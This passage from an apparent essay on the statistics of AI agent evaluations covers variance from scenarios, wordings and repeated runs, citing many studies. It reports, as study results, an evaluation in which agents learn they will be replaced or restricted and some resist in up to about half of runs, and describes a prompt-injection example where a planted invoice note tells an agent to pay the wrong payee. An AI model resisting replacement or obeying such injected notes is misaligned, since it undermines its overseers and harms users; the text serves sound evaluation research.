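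Most of the repeated runs did little to narrow the interval. The ten rates imply a variance component of about 0.0225 between scenarios and about 0.15 between runs of one prompt. The first figure includes any effect of wording, since each scenario has only one prompt. With 24 runs per scenario instead of 240, the interval would have been about ±12.1 points, only slightly wider. Spreading the same 2,400 runs over 100 such scenarios would have narrowed it to about ±3.4 points.

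When Del Pinal and colleagues compared the models within one scenario, they treated the 240 runs as independent, which is correct for a comparison on a single prompt. To compare the averages, they used a paired t-test on the ten scenario rates because, as they explain when reporting results for another group of models, "ten prompts are not 2,460 independent observations".

Whether the Subordinate and Helpful models differ significantly depends on the choice of test. The Subordinate model's average is 4.7 points higher. If all the runs were independent, that gap would be about 4.1 standard errors, much more than chance would be likely to produce. The paper's test gives p = 0.301, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 30% of the time even if the models did not differ across scenarios of this kind. The p-value is this high because the results varied by scenario. The Subordinate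 model was significantly worse in four of the ten scenarios, significantly better in two, and about the same in the rest, so ten other scenarios could easily reverse the order.

Ten scenarios can still be enough for a comparison when the difference is large and consistent. The Virtuous model took the harmful step less often than the Helpful model in all ten, by 14.9 points on average, and the same test gives p = 0.0002.

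The error bars in the paper's chart of the Mistral-Large results were calculated less carefully. Each is one binomial standard error, which for the Helpful model's average is 0.8 points instead of 4.8. A reader who judged by those bars would see a clear gap between the Helpful and Subordinate models that the paper's own test does not support.

### Families of related scenarios

Counting scenarios can also overstate the evidence, because some scenarios are closely related. Suppose the shop's staff wrote their 50 scenarios from ten policy documents, five from each. If the agent misreads the document on damaged goods, it may fail all five scenarios based on it. Similarly, an agent that cannot get a codebase to run may fail several programming tasks drawn from it. One way to spot related scenarios is to ask whether a single change, such as a rewritten policy, would affect several of them.

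Families add a level above the scenario. With F families of equal size and S scenarios in total, the variance of the score becomes

Var(mean) = σ²_F/F + σ²_S/S + σ²_W/(SW) + σ²_R/(SWR)

Here σ²_F is the variance between families, and σ²_S is now only the variance between scenarios of the same family. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 0.06 of the shop's scenario component of 0.10 lies between policy documents and 0.04 within them. The variance of the score is then 0.06/10 + 0.04/50 + 0.00015 + 0.00008 = 0.00703. The standard error is 8.4 points, compared with 4.7 when all 50 scenarios were unrelated, and the effective sample size falls from 94 runs to 30. Writing more scenarios from the same ten documents could not bring the standard error below 7.7 points.

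Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic, a test of school arithmetic, from 100 problems in a public test. They turned each problem into a template and filled it with new names and numbers 50 times. New numbers change the correct answer, so each version counts as a separate scenario, which gives 5,000 scenarios in 100 families. They reported in 2025 that 25 models consistently did worse on the new problems than on the originals, and concluded that the models lacked genuine reasoning.

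Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test with 20 of the models. They analysed the answers with a *mixed model*, a regression that estimated the effect of switching from old to new problems while allowing each template its own difficulty. To measure the uncertainty, they redrew the 100 templates at random 2,000 times, keeping all versions of a template together. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change.

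The new problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed. Once Długosz and colleagues allowed for this, four of the eight changes were no longer significant. They then tested the eight models with four other prompt formats, two of which asked for a solution in Python code. Five models showed no significant change with any of the four formats, and the other three changed significantly with only one or two.

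These results weaken the general claim, but they do not show that the models did equally well on both sets, because a real drop can fail to reach significance with only 100 templates. But 20 separate tests at the 5% level would also produce one false positive on average even if no model's underlying performance had changed. The fact that so many models moved in the same direction adds little, since they all faced the same templates and the same larger numbers. The remaining evidence supports a decline in some models under some prompt formats.

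Another evaluation by Del Pinal and colleagues also uses related scenarios. The agent learns that its company plans to replace or restrict it, and a judge records whether it objects or resists. The 240 prompts combine only six company settings, such as a hotel and a broadcaster, with five kinds of decision and eight versions of the agent's goal. Among models built on Qwen3.5, the Virtuous one acted against the decision in 51.2% of runs and the Subordinate one in 29.3%. Del Pinal and colleagues report a p-value of about 10⁻⁴³, using the 240 prompts as the units.

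The gap ranges from 13 to 29 points across the six settings. If the settings are treated as the units instead, a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.0002 and a 95% interval of 21.9 ± 5.5 points for the gap. (This calculation is also not from the paper.) The difference still holds because it has the same direction in every setting, but the evidence that it would extend to a seventh company is far weaker than the p-value of 10⁻⁴³ suggests.

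### When nobody drew the scenarios at random

These calculations treat scenarios as a random sample, but evaluators rarely choose them at random. They write scenarios that seem important or whose outcome a program can check. If the ten company scenarios were not drawn from a larger set, it is hard to say what population the 78.2% describes, and the ±10.9 points seem to measure random sampling error even though there was no random sampling.

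Raaijmakers and colleagues (1999) raised a similar objection to Clark in *How to Deal with "The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy"*. They acknowledged that Clark's critique had changed how researchers analysed their experiments, but disputed how researchers had applied it. As Schuurman (2011) summarises the argument, Clark's method assumes that experimenters sample words randomly and independently, which they don't always do. Often they match the words in different conditions for difficulty, or rotate the same words through all the conditions. Differences between words then largely cancel, and an ordinary test across participants is enough.

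Running two agents on the same scenarios also removes shared difficulty from the comparison between them, but not from either agent's own score. It doesn't remove differences in how each scenario affects the two agents. For example, the Subordinate model was 29 points worse than the Helpful one on the contaminated lot but 17 points better on the consumer data terms.

An evaluator can answer the objection by restricting the claim to the scenarios and prompts tested. In these ten scenarios, with these prompts, the Helpful model took the harmful step in 78.2% of runs, with a 95% interval of about ±1.5 points. The interval is slightly narrower than ±1.7 because it includes only chance variation between runs of the same prompt. This claim does not require a hypothetical population of scenarios. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*,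 recommends limiting claims to the scope a study has demonstrated and reporting the number of clusters as well as the number of observations.

As Wang argued, the restricted claim is often too narrow to be useful. Del Pinal and colleagues, for example, want to know how virtuous or subordinate AI systems behave in general. An evaluator who wants the wider claim has to describe a population and sample from it. The shop could take last year's customer messages, remove duplicates, and draw 50 at random to turn into scenarios. Ball and colleagues likewise drew their lists at random from the 2²⁰ possible 20-item lists of mangoes and peaches, so their margin of error was correct for that population, but applying it to counting in general would have been a mistake.

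Rare or dangerous situations may have no records to draw from. An evaluator could instead list the features that vary (the industry, the kind of harm, who gives the order, whether anyone objects) and choose combinations at random. The population is then every situation this procedure could produce. It is artificial, but other people can inspect the list and argue about what it leaves out.

Variation between scenarios is a useful warning even when they are hand-picked. A rough calculation from the spread of the ten company scenarios puts the Helpful model's rate on an eleventh, written in the same way, anywhere from about 42% to 100%. This assumes that the eleventh would resemble the first ten as much as they resemble one another. The interval could be too wide if the ten were written to be as different as possible, and badly off-centre if they include only scenarios that earlier models failed.

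### Kinds of situation that nobody included

Del Pinal and colleagues compared their ten scenarios with the categories of HarmBench, an existing safety test. Seven involve illegal acts and two involve cybercrime, but none involves harassing a named person. In all ten, an employer gives the order and an expert has already warned against it in writing. The interval from 67% to 89% therefore cannot be applied to harassment, or to harmful orders that nobody has questioned.

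The error from leaving out the shop's gift-card customers could be large. Suppose these customers send 20% of requests, and the agent succeeds on 30% of theirs and 70% of everyone else's. The true success rate is then 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 30% = 62%. A test with 1,000 different scenarios, none about gift cards, would probably give a score near 70% with an interval of ±2.8 points, which excludes the true rate. With 50 scenarios, the interval of ±9.3 points would include 62%, but only because it is so wide.

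If the shop knows from its sales records that gift cards account for 20% of requests, it can calculate how much the omission could matter. The agent's success rate on those requests must be between 0% and 100%, so the overall rate must be between 56% and 76%, before allowing for sampling error. Adding even ten gift-card scenarios would narrow that range considerably, while adding a thousand more of the kinds already in the test would leave it just as wide.

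## Wordings: how much phrasing changes the result

Wording adds only 0.00015 to the variance of the shop's score, compared with 0.002 for scenarios. This assumes that the four messages in each scenario are a fair sample of what customers write. If the staff wrote every message clearly and politely but many customers are vague, the score could be several points too high, and the standard error would not show it. The shop therefore needs to know whether some styles are harder for the agent on average, as well as how much success on a single task varies between phrasings.

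### A shift in the average and a spread within tasks

Rewording a request can make every task harder by about the same amount, or make some tasks harder and others easier. The table gives invented success rates for four tasks, each worded three ways.

| Task | Plain | Formal | Chatty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked kettle | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| Lost parcel | 70% | 60% | 100% |
| Wrong colour | 80% | 70% | 50% |
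| Late delivery | 40% | 30% | 70% |
| Average | 70% | 60% | 70% |

Formal requests lower the agent's success rate by 10 points on every task. Chatty requests raise or lower the success rate on each task by 30 points but leave the average at 70%, so an evaluator who looked only at the averages would conclude that chattiness makes no difference.

In a crossed design, these two effects belong to different variance components. Suppose plain and formal requests are the only templates and are equally common. Each success rate is then 5 points from its task's average, and the formal rate is always the lower one, so the template component σ²_T is 0.05² = 0.0025 and the wording component σ²_W is zero. If the two templates are plain and chatty instead, each rate is 15 points from its task's average, but the differences cancel across tasks, so σ²_T is zero and σ²_W is 0.15² = 0.0225. The shop's σ²_W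 is 0.03, which means that a message's success rate typically differs from its scenario's average by about 17 points.

Adding scenarios reduces the error from the spread, but not the error from a style that all the messages share. If the staff wrote only plain messages and half the customers wrote formally, the score would be 5 points too high no matter how many scenarios the test included. A nested test that drew each message at random from both styles would avoid this error, and the difference between the styles would become part of σ²_W.

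Opposite effects also occur in real data. *Say It Another Way* (2025) reports results on paraphrased questions from BBQ, a test of social bias in language models. Changing the grammatical voice lowered accuracy by 7.34% on questions about disability but raised it by 3.1% on questions about sexual orientation. Averaging over all questions and paraphrase types hid much of this variation.

### Typos do more damage than paraphrases

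In Brittlebench, Romanou and colleagues measured the average shift in scores when they altered the questions in eight tests. Six were multiple-choice, including MMLU (general knowledge) and GPQA (graduate-level science), and the other two required the model to write out a solution. They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families.

The changes fell into four groups. Word-level changes introduced typos, split or merged words, added spaces, or deleted common words such as "of". Padding put spaces, quotation marks or blank lines around the question. Augmentation added a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase. In the last group, another model, GPT-4o, paraphrased the question by changing the vocabulary, changing the sentence structure, or rewriting it freely.

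The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, on the six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Original accuracy | Typos | New vocabulary | New sentence structure | Free paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | −4.3 | −0.1 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | −9.3 | −4.8 | −5.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen-32b | 81.5% | −7.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 66.4% | −7.5 | −0.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
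| Llama3.1-8b | 43.5% | −9.3 | +2.7 | +1.8 | +3.2 |

Typos lowered every model's score, but the default setting was severe, giving each word a 50% chance of being selected for a typo. Paraphrases made little difference to most models and raised the smallest Llama's score. In the worst case, they lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.38 points and GPT-5's by 5.66 points.

The figure for GPT-5 is very uncertain. Its 95% interval ran from 0.69 to 12.35 points when Romanou and colleagues resampled the six tests. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and it lost about 4 points when they only added a persona, so its losses may have little to do with paraphrasing itself.

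None of these figures measures how much results vary across wordings of the same question. Claude's average could have stayed almost unchanged because the paraphrases rarely affected its answers, or because they corrected about as many answers as they made wrong.

### Half of the variance, at most

Romanou and colleagues calculated how much of the variance in correctness came from differences between versions of the same question. The share was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial models. By test, it was more than half on MMLU and GPQA, while differences between questions were the larger source of variance on the other four multiple-choice tests.

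These shares are upper bounds on the effect of the prompt, because each version was run only once and the shares therefore include chance variation. Romanou and colleagues assume this variation was negligible because the models' output was close to deterministic (they ran Claude at temperature zero, for example). If they are right, the bounds are close to the true values for those settings.

Temperature zero can exaggerate the effect of small changes in wording, though. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of answering a question correctly with one wording and a 45% chance with another. With ordinary sampling, the wording component for this question is 0.05² = 0.0025. If temperature zero makes the model always give the more likely of two possible answers, it is always right with the first wording and always wrong with the second. The component is then 0.25, a hundred times as large. An evaluator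 should therefore measure the wording component at the temperature the agent will use in practice.

The shares also combine all types of change, including the heavy typos, so they can't be used to estimate how much ordinary paraphrasing matters. Some of the variation may also come from grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and traced much of their apparent sensitivity to graders that rejected correct answers in an unexpected form. Using a language model as the grader substantially reduced the variation. This problem is smaller for the shop, because its checker is based on the database and not on how the agent phrases its reply.

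Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases, counting any change in order, however small. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and swapping one pair of neighbours among six models lowers it to 0.94. In tests without worked examples in the prompt, the average correlation with the original ranking was between 0.84 and 0.89 for the three types of paraphrase, about what two or three such swaps would produce. Extra blank lines changed the ranking more, with a correlation of 0.63.

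### Indirect and formal requests to agents

Answering a multiple-choice question takes one step, whereas an agent has to work out what the user wants and then carry it out. In *Lost in the Request*, Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026) tested whether phrasing affects how well email assistants do this. They used 50 conversations from ToolTalk, where the agent handles a series of requests with 28 tools, and 90 email tasks from WorkBench, where the agent has to leave a simulated office in the correct final state. They also tested a system that only finds emails and answers questions about them.

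A language model rewrote each request in ten styles. Four were plain rewrites meant to change little, and six were more distinctive, such as formal or emotional. In an indirect request, the user hints at what they want, as when a customer of the shop might write, "I was hoping to get my money back for the kettle, since it came cracked." A rule-based program also produced versions in four varieties of English. These versions are a worst case because the program used as many of each variety's grammatical features as it could.

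Chen and colleagues ran each version three times with GPT-5.6 Terra and compared it with the original request. For nine of the 14 versions, the table shows the change in success rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Version | ToolTalk (original 52.7%) | WorkBench (original 90.7%) |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect | −22.4 (−35.4 to −10.9) | −10.7 (−17.8 to −4.1) |
| Formal | −13.9 (−22.9 to −5.6) | −12.2 (−21.1 to −4.1) |
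| Indian English | −14.7 (−25.3 to −4.7) | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.3) |
| Ungrammatical | −9.3 (−18.7 to 0.0) | −4.1 (−9.6 to +1.5) |
| Concise | −9.0 (−16.7 to −2.1) | +4.1 (−0.4 to +8.9) |
| Emotional | −8.7 (−18.7 to +0.7) | −8.5 (−15.6 to −1.9) |
| Verbose | −4.7 (−13.3 to +4.0) | −1.9 (−7.0 to +3.3) |
| Casual | −4.0 (−12.7 to +4.0) | −0.4 (−5.6 to +4.8) |
| Calm | +1.3 (−4.7 to +7.3) | −1.9 (−6.7 to +3.0) |

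Indirect and formal requests caused clear losses on both tests. Most other effects were smaller or appeared on only one test, and concise requests may have helped on WorkBench. Ten of the 28 agent comparisons were statistically significant at the 5% level, whereas chance alone would produce one or two. Chen and colleagues did not correct for the number of comparisons, so the borderline results are weak evidence. The loss from indirect requests is better supported because it also appeared on ToolTalk with two other models, GPT-5.4 mini (19.7 points) and Kimi-K2.6 (14.3 points).

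A ToolTalk conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes every required tool call and takes no incorrect action. A single missed call fails the whole conversation, which helps explain why the losses are so large.

The agents mostly failed by doing too little. On ToolTalk, the share of required calls they made fell by 11.3 points with indirect requests and 10.3 points with formal ones. The rate of incorrect actions did not change significantly, although 50 conversations are too few to rule out a modest increase. On WorkBench, formal requests raised the share of tasks in which the agent made no tool call from 0.4% to 12.2%, and unwanted changes to the simulated office became less common. But with indirect requests on WorkBench, the agent nearly always did something, and its calls matched the required ones less closely.

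Chen and colleagues suggest that agents do worse when the main request is less explicit. In an indirect request, the verb that names the action often disappears, and in a formal one it often moves into a subordinate clause, as in "I would be grateful if you could forward the report." This can't be the whole explanation, because on WorkBench the original verb remained the main verb about as often in formal requests (15.5%) as in verbose ones (14.4%), yet formal wording lowered performance by 12.2 points and verbose wording by only 1.9.

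### How far the effect varied between conversations

The published results for the agents are mainly average shifts, but the intervals also contain information about the spread. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the number of conversations gives the standard deviation of the change across conversations. (These calculations are rough and do not come from the paper.)

On ToolTalk, rewriting the requests in Black South African English left the average unchanged at 52.7%, but the changes in individual conversations had a standard deviation of about 26 points. Much of this spread is probably chance, since each version ran only three times. With the shop's rollout component of 0.08, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 23 points. Calm rewrites, which altered the requests very little, produced one of about 22 points.

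For indirect requests, the standard deviation was about 44 points. Even if every conversation had been equally difficult, so that all the variance within each version came from chance, three runs per version would have produced a standard deviation of only about 39 points. Indirectness therefore probably lowered scores much more in some conversations than in others. To measure that variation, an evaluator would need to estimate the rollout component from repeated runs.

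In the question-answering test, individual answers changed in both directions. Emotional phrasing raised accuracy by 0.5 points on 394 questions. The published p-value and the net change imply that ten answers changed, six from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Formal phrasing lowered accuracy by 1.0 point on 400 questions, and the same calculation gives eight answers lost and four gained. The system answered each version only once, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

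### Whether a rewording still poses the same task

An agent can also fail a reworded request because the rewording has changed the task. "I see the kettle has arrived with a crack in it" might come from a customer who wants a refund, a replacement or an apology. If the checker accepts only a refund and the agent can't ask what the customer wants, the agent can fail by making a reasonable guess.

Typos rarely change what a request asks for. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a language model compared 50 requests containing typos with the originals and found none whose intent had changed. Rewriting a request as an indirect hint changes it more often. Chen and colleagues asked a model whether each rewritten request still asked for exactly the same thing, and on WorkBench only 73.3% of the indirect versions passed. Many no longer identified which record to change. After all the checks, only 64 of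 the 90 indirect requests remained. The results for that comparison still list 90 tasks, so it is unclear whether the 10.7-point loss includes requests that failed the checks.

A method that takes less work is to convert the original and the reworded text into *embeddings*, lists of numbers that lie close together when the texts are similar, and to accept the rewording if it falls within a set distance of the original. In *What Counts as the Same Task?*, Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026) show that this method can work very badly. They kept the user's request fixed and changed the records that the agent reads, so their results apply to rewording only by analogy.

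In one of their examples, an agent has to pay an invoice to payee A. An attacker adds a note to the invoice telling the agent to pay B. The correct payee is still A, so this is a valid test of whether the agent resists the attack. If someone changes the payee on the invoice itself to B, the task is different, and an agent that pays B has done nothing wrong.

Shahriyar and colleagues replace the distance rule with an *executable contract*, a program that checks each changed test case before the agent runs. The contract lists the facts that must stay the same (such as the amount and the payee), the outcome that counts as success, and the allowed edits. A test case is valid if it is well formed, contains only allowed edits, keeps the listed facts and outcome, and still leaves an approved way to complete the task.

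The comparison of the rules used 64 test tasks with 28 versions each. Four small models ran every version with each of two system prompts, which gave 14,336 runs, and the same stored runs were scored under each rule. The distance limits were set so that 95% of harmless edits in a separate set of tasks would pass. Across four embedding models, these limits accepted 75–100% of the edits that changed the task and rejected 24–45% of the valid hostile notes. Adding a note changes more of the text than replacing a name does, even though only the new name changes the task.

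These errors changed the conclusions about one model, Mistral-7B. With only a distance limit, it appeared vulnerable on all 64 tasks. When each test case also had to satisfy the contract, it appeared vulnerable on only 26, because every apparently successful attack on the other 38 had changed the task. The distance limit had also excluded many valid attacks, so with the contract alone the count was 48 tasks.

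Which edits a contract accepts still depends on what its author decides to protect. Shahriyar and colleagues applied three contracts to the same 192 edits. One accepted 64, another accepted 80 because it allowed a backup route to the same outcome, and a deliberately careless one that ignored the recipient accepted 128.

The shop could write a similar contract for its messages. In the kettle scenario, the customer must want a refund for the kettle, paid to the original card, and must be able to supply any missing detail if the agent asks. A message about the mug would violate this contract even if it shared nearly all its words with a valid message. A program can check names and amounts, but a person or a language model has to judge whether a free-form message still asks for a refund.

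People may also notice differences between wordings that similarity scores miss. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an average embedding similarity of 0.93 between reworded instructions for model graders, well above the usual threshold of 0.80. Three people who judged whether the pairs required the same task gave them an average of 76 out of 100, though the two scales aren't comparable.

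Even a few rewordings that change the task can inflate the wording component. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), human annotators found that 319 of 328 paraphrased agent instructions (97.3%) kept the original task, and the other nine stayed in the benchmark. If 2.7% of the shop's messages also changed the task and the agent always failed them, the score would fall by only about two points. But the wording component would rise from 0.03 to about 0.045, and the evaluator would attribute the increase to the agent's sensitivity to phrasing rather than to the faulty messages.

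### Wordings written by people and by models

Evaluators often use a language model to write paraphrases because they need too many to write by hand. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, covers 53,966 questions.

Paraphrases written by models may be easier to understand than real requests. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have standardised the language of the questions, or that the models being tested may prefer text written by a model. Either could explain why its paraphrases reduced performance so little. They note that Sun and colleagues (2024) found consistent drops in performance when people wrote the paraphrases. However, the two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different models, and Sun and colleagues reworded the instructions rather than the questions.

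Model-written paraphrases can also be too similar to one another. When Chen and colleagues asked for one rewrite per request, the model kept using the same stock opening, so the results would have reflected a single phrase rather than a style. They instead asked for six rewrites at a time, each with a different approach, and from those that passed the automatic checks chose the one whose opening words they had used least. Without such a step, the spread between wordings could look smaller than it is among real users.

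Two studies have compared people with simulated users in agent tests. In one, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), 451 people and 31 language models played the customer in the same 165 tasks from *τ-bench*, with the same agent. The models were more uniform and cooperative than the people, gave more information at the start, and objected less when something went wrong. These differences could change how often the agent succeeded.

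Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for the retail tasks in the same test. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Simulated customers understated the agent's performance on difficult tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. They were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

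Both studies support using real people, but neither isolates the effect of a request's wording. The customers held whole conversations, so the differences also reflect which facts they revealed and when, and how they responded to mistakes. To estimate the variance due to wording, an evaluator would need opening messages from several people for each scenario and several runs of each message.

Some agent tests use realistic human text but don't provide such a comparison. *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has 108 tasks with short, vague instructions written to resemble what users type, and the agent has to work out the missing details from files and databases. Each task has only one instruction, so the test can't measure how much another phrasing would change the result. For coding agents, *RealSWE* (2026) creates requests by rearranging the text of the original problem statement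 without rewriting it. This avoids a model's style but limits the variations to what the original author wrote.

The shop needs only 200 messages, few enough for people to write. It could show four people the order record and a photograph of the cracked kettle, and ask each to write to customer service for a refund. A written description of the problem would be easier to prepare, but people might copy its phrasing. The shop could also check how often customers hint, ramble or leave out details in past messages, and match those rates in the test.

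Matching customers' mix of phrasing styles matters more to the shop's score than measuring the spread precisely. If the true wording component were 0.06 instead of 0.03, the standard error would rise only from 4.7 to 4.9 points. But if 30% of customers hinted at what they wanted, and hints lowered the agent's success rate by 20 points, a test containing only direct requests would overstate that rate by 6 points.

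## Rollouts: what repeating the same request reveals and what it cannot

The shop can send each of its 200 messages again unchanged. Any difference between the results for the same message is rollout variance, which is 0.08 in the running example. Repeated runs are easy to collect because nobody has to write anything new, and they show how consistent the agent is.

### Why two runs of the same message differ

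A language model produces its output in tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running the model picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Two runs of the same request often differ even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most probable token. This is partly because of the rounding and batching that Rabanser and colleagues noted. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) also lists parallel processing and hardware differences. Rounding can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Differences like this are tiny in a real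 model, but they can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally probable.

The agent's environment also varies between runs. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, 7.3% of runs failed because the program exceeded the site's time limit. Running time differs between submissions, so identical code can pass one time and fail the next.

Simulated users also add variation. In *EVA-Bench*, a model plays the caller. In tests of four voice agents, automatic checks rejected 12.0% of trials because the simulated caller made errors, nearly all of which involved straying from its instructions. The framework reran those trials, but without such checks they would have counted as inconsistency in the agent. When a model grades the results, changes in its verdicts add further variation.

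### How one word can decide a run

A language model bases each new token on all the text before it, so once two runs differ by one token, the probabilities of every later token differ too. In an agent, this difference can lead to a different tool call, whose result the model then reads as part of its input.

Bjarnason and colleagues traced this process on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which a coding agent must fix a reported problem in an open-source project and automated tests check the result. One task asked for a new method in Django, a framework for building websites. The model Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature zero, and both runs began with the same 93 tokens. One run then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, inserted the method in the wrong place and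 broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, read more of the code and solved the task.

Most pairs of runs diverged within the first 1% of the *trajectory*, the full record of what the model wrote and what its tools returned. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

Diverging later did not make that model's scores steadier. Their standard deviation across repeated runs was 1.0 point at both temperatures. Many early differences are probably harmless changes in phrasing, and an agent that tests its own work can recover from a poor start. Bjarnason and colleagues expect longer tasks to magnify small differences. This is plausible, but their evidence is the early divergence, not a comparison of short and long tasks.

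### Sixty thousand runs of a coding test

To measure how much scores vary, Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two harnesses, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They ran each combination at the model's recommended temperature and at zero. Ten runs of all 500 tasks in each of the 12 configurations produced 60,000 trajectories. The table shows half of the configurations, with success rates in per cent and standard deviations in percentage points.

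| Model and harness | Temperature | Average | Standard deviation | Lowest and highest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 1.0 | 28.8–32.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4 | 1.0 | 18.2–21.4 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 1.1 | 61.8–65.0 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 0 | 63.8 | 1.6 | 60.6–66.6 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 1.4 | 21.4–26.4 |
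| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3 | 1.8 | 19.8–25.2 |

Across the 12 configurations, the gap between the lowest and highest run ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. This gap tends to grow with the number of runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about three standard deviations on average, and a hundred span about five. The standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, is a better guide to how far another run's score is likely to fall from the mean.

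Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the standard deviation in any configuration. It also lowered DeepSWE-preview's success rate in nano-agent by 11 points. An evaluator who chose temperature zero to get more repeatable results would not have got them, and would have measured a much weaker agent.

Many published improvements are small compared with this variation. If two agents each run once and their scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. A gain of two or three points could easily be due to chance, even if we only want to compare the agents on these 500 tasks.

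The spread of the run scores also gives a rough estimate of the rollout component. If chance affects each task independently, the variance of a run's average score over 500 tasks is σ²_R/500. Averaged over the 12 configurations, the published standard deviations then imply a σ²_R of about 0.09, or about half of the average total variance of 0.19. This calculation is not from the paper. The agents succeeded on 16% to 64% of tasks. An agent with a 95% success rate would have a total variance of only 0.0475, so the standard deviation of its 500-task score between runs would be at most one point.

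### More rollouts of the same scenarios

If the shop has one message for each of its 50 scenarios and can only add rollouts, the variance of the score is (0.10 + 0.03 + 0.08/R)/50. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for new scenarios and for these 50 messages alone.

| Rollouts per message | Total runs | Standard error, new scenarios | Standard error, these messages only |
|---|---|---|---|
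| 1 | 50 | 6.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 100 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 250 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | – | 5.1 | 0 |

For new scenarios, even an unlimited number of rollouts would lower the standard error only from 6.5 points to 5.1, and the first five rollouts achieve most of that reduction. The shop could also reach 5.1 points by running 81 scenarios once each.

Zhou and colleagues call this limit the *variance ceiling*, defined as the variance of the score with one run per problem divided by the variance with unlimited runs. For the shop it is 0.21/0.13 = 1.62, so repetition can narrow a confidence interval by at most 21%. When each problem has a single wording, the ceiling equals one divided by the intraclass correlation, because both compare the total variance with the part that repetition cannot remove.

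In Zhou and colleagues' programming test, the intraclass correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 across models. The ceiling had a median of 1.34 and ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, so unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one. The ceiling changed little between the two prompts, with a median shift of 0.05. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs in a test like theirs is to estimate the variance components, which requires more than one run per problem.

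This limit also affects advice about how many runs to make. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference, and 36 runs for a one-point difference. These run counts are enough to compare agents on the test's 500 tasks, but not to decide which agent is better at fixing software in general.

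### Why published estimates disagree

Depending on the study, repetition accounts for anywhere from about 1% to nearly all of the variance in test results. *EVA-Bench* is at the high end. In it, 12 voice agents handled each of 213 scenarios five times. The scenarios are calls to an airline, a healthcare HR desk and an IT helpdesk. In an analysis of some of these agents, repeated trials consistently accounted for more of the variance than scenarios did. Trials accounted for 40–80% of the variance on metrics graded by a model and 53–100% on metrics calculated by a fixed rule, while scenarios accounted for at most 47%.

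*ReasonBENCH* (Potamitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) found repeat effects at the low end, accounting for only 0.6% of the variance in a comparison of 12 models and 1.2% in a separate comparison of ten reasoning strategies with a single model. The study ran every combination 30 times on six sets of problems in areas such as mathematics, programming and science.

A smaller set of results shows the role of chance clearly. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) tested coding assistants on 16 Java tasks, each with a relaxed and a rude simulated user. One agent, built on the model GLM-5.1, ran five times on each of the 32 combinations of task and user. It passed the automatic checks every time on 15 combinations, failed every time on one, and had mixed results on the other 16.

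| Source | Kind of test | Share of variance from chance | Variance being divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | programs written in one turn | 5–41% | one model's results |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | coding agents | about 50% (calculated above) | one agent's results |
| Podivilov and colleagues | coding agent with simulated users | about 60% (calculated from the 32 results) | one agent's results |
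| *EVA-Bench* | voice agents | 40–100% | one agent's scores on one metric |
| Potamitis and colleagues | reasoning problems | 0.6–1.2% for repeat effects | results of many systems on six tests |

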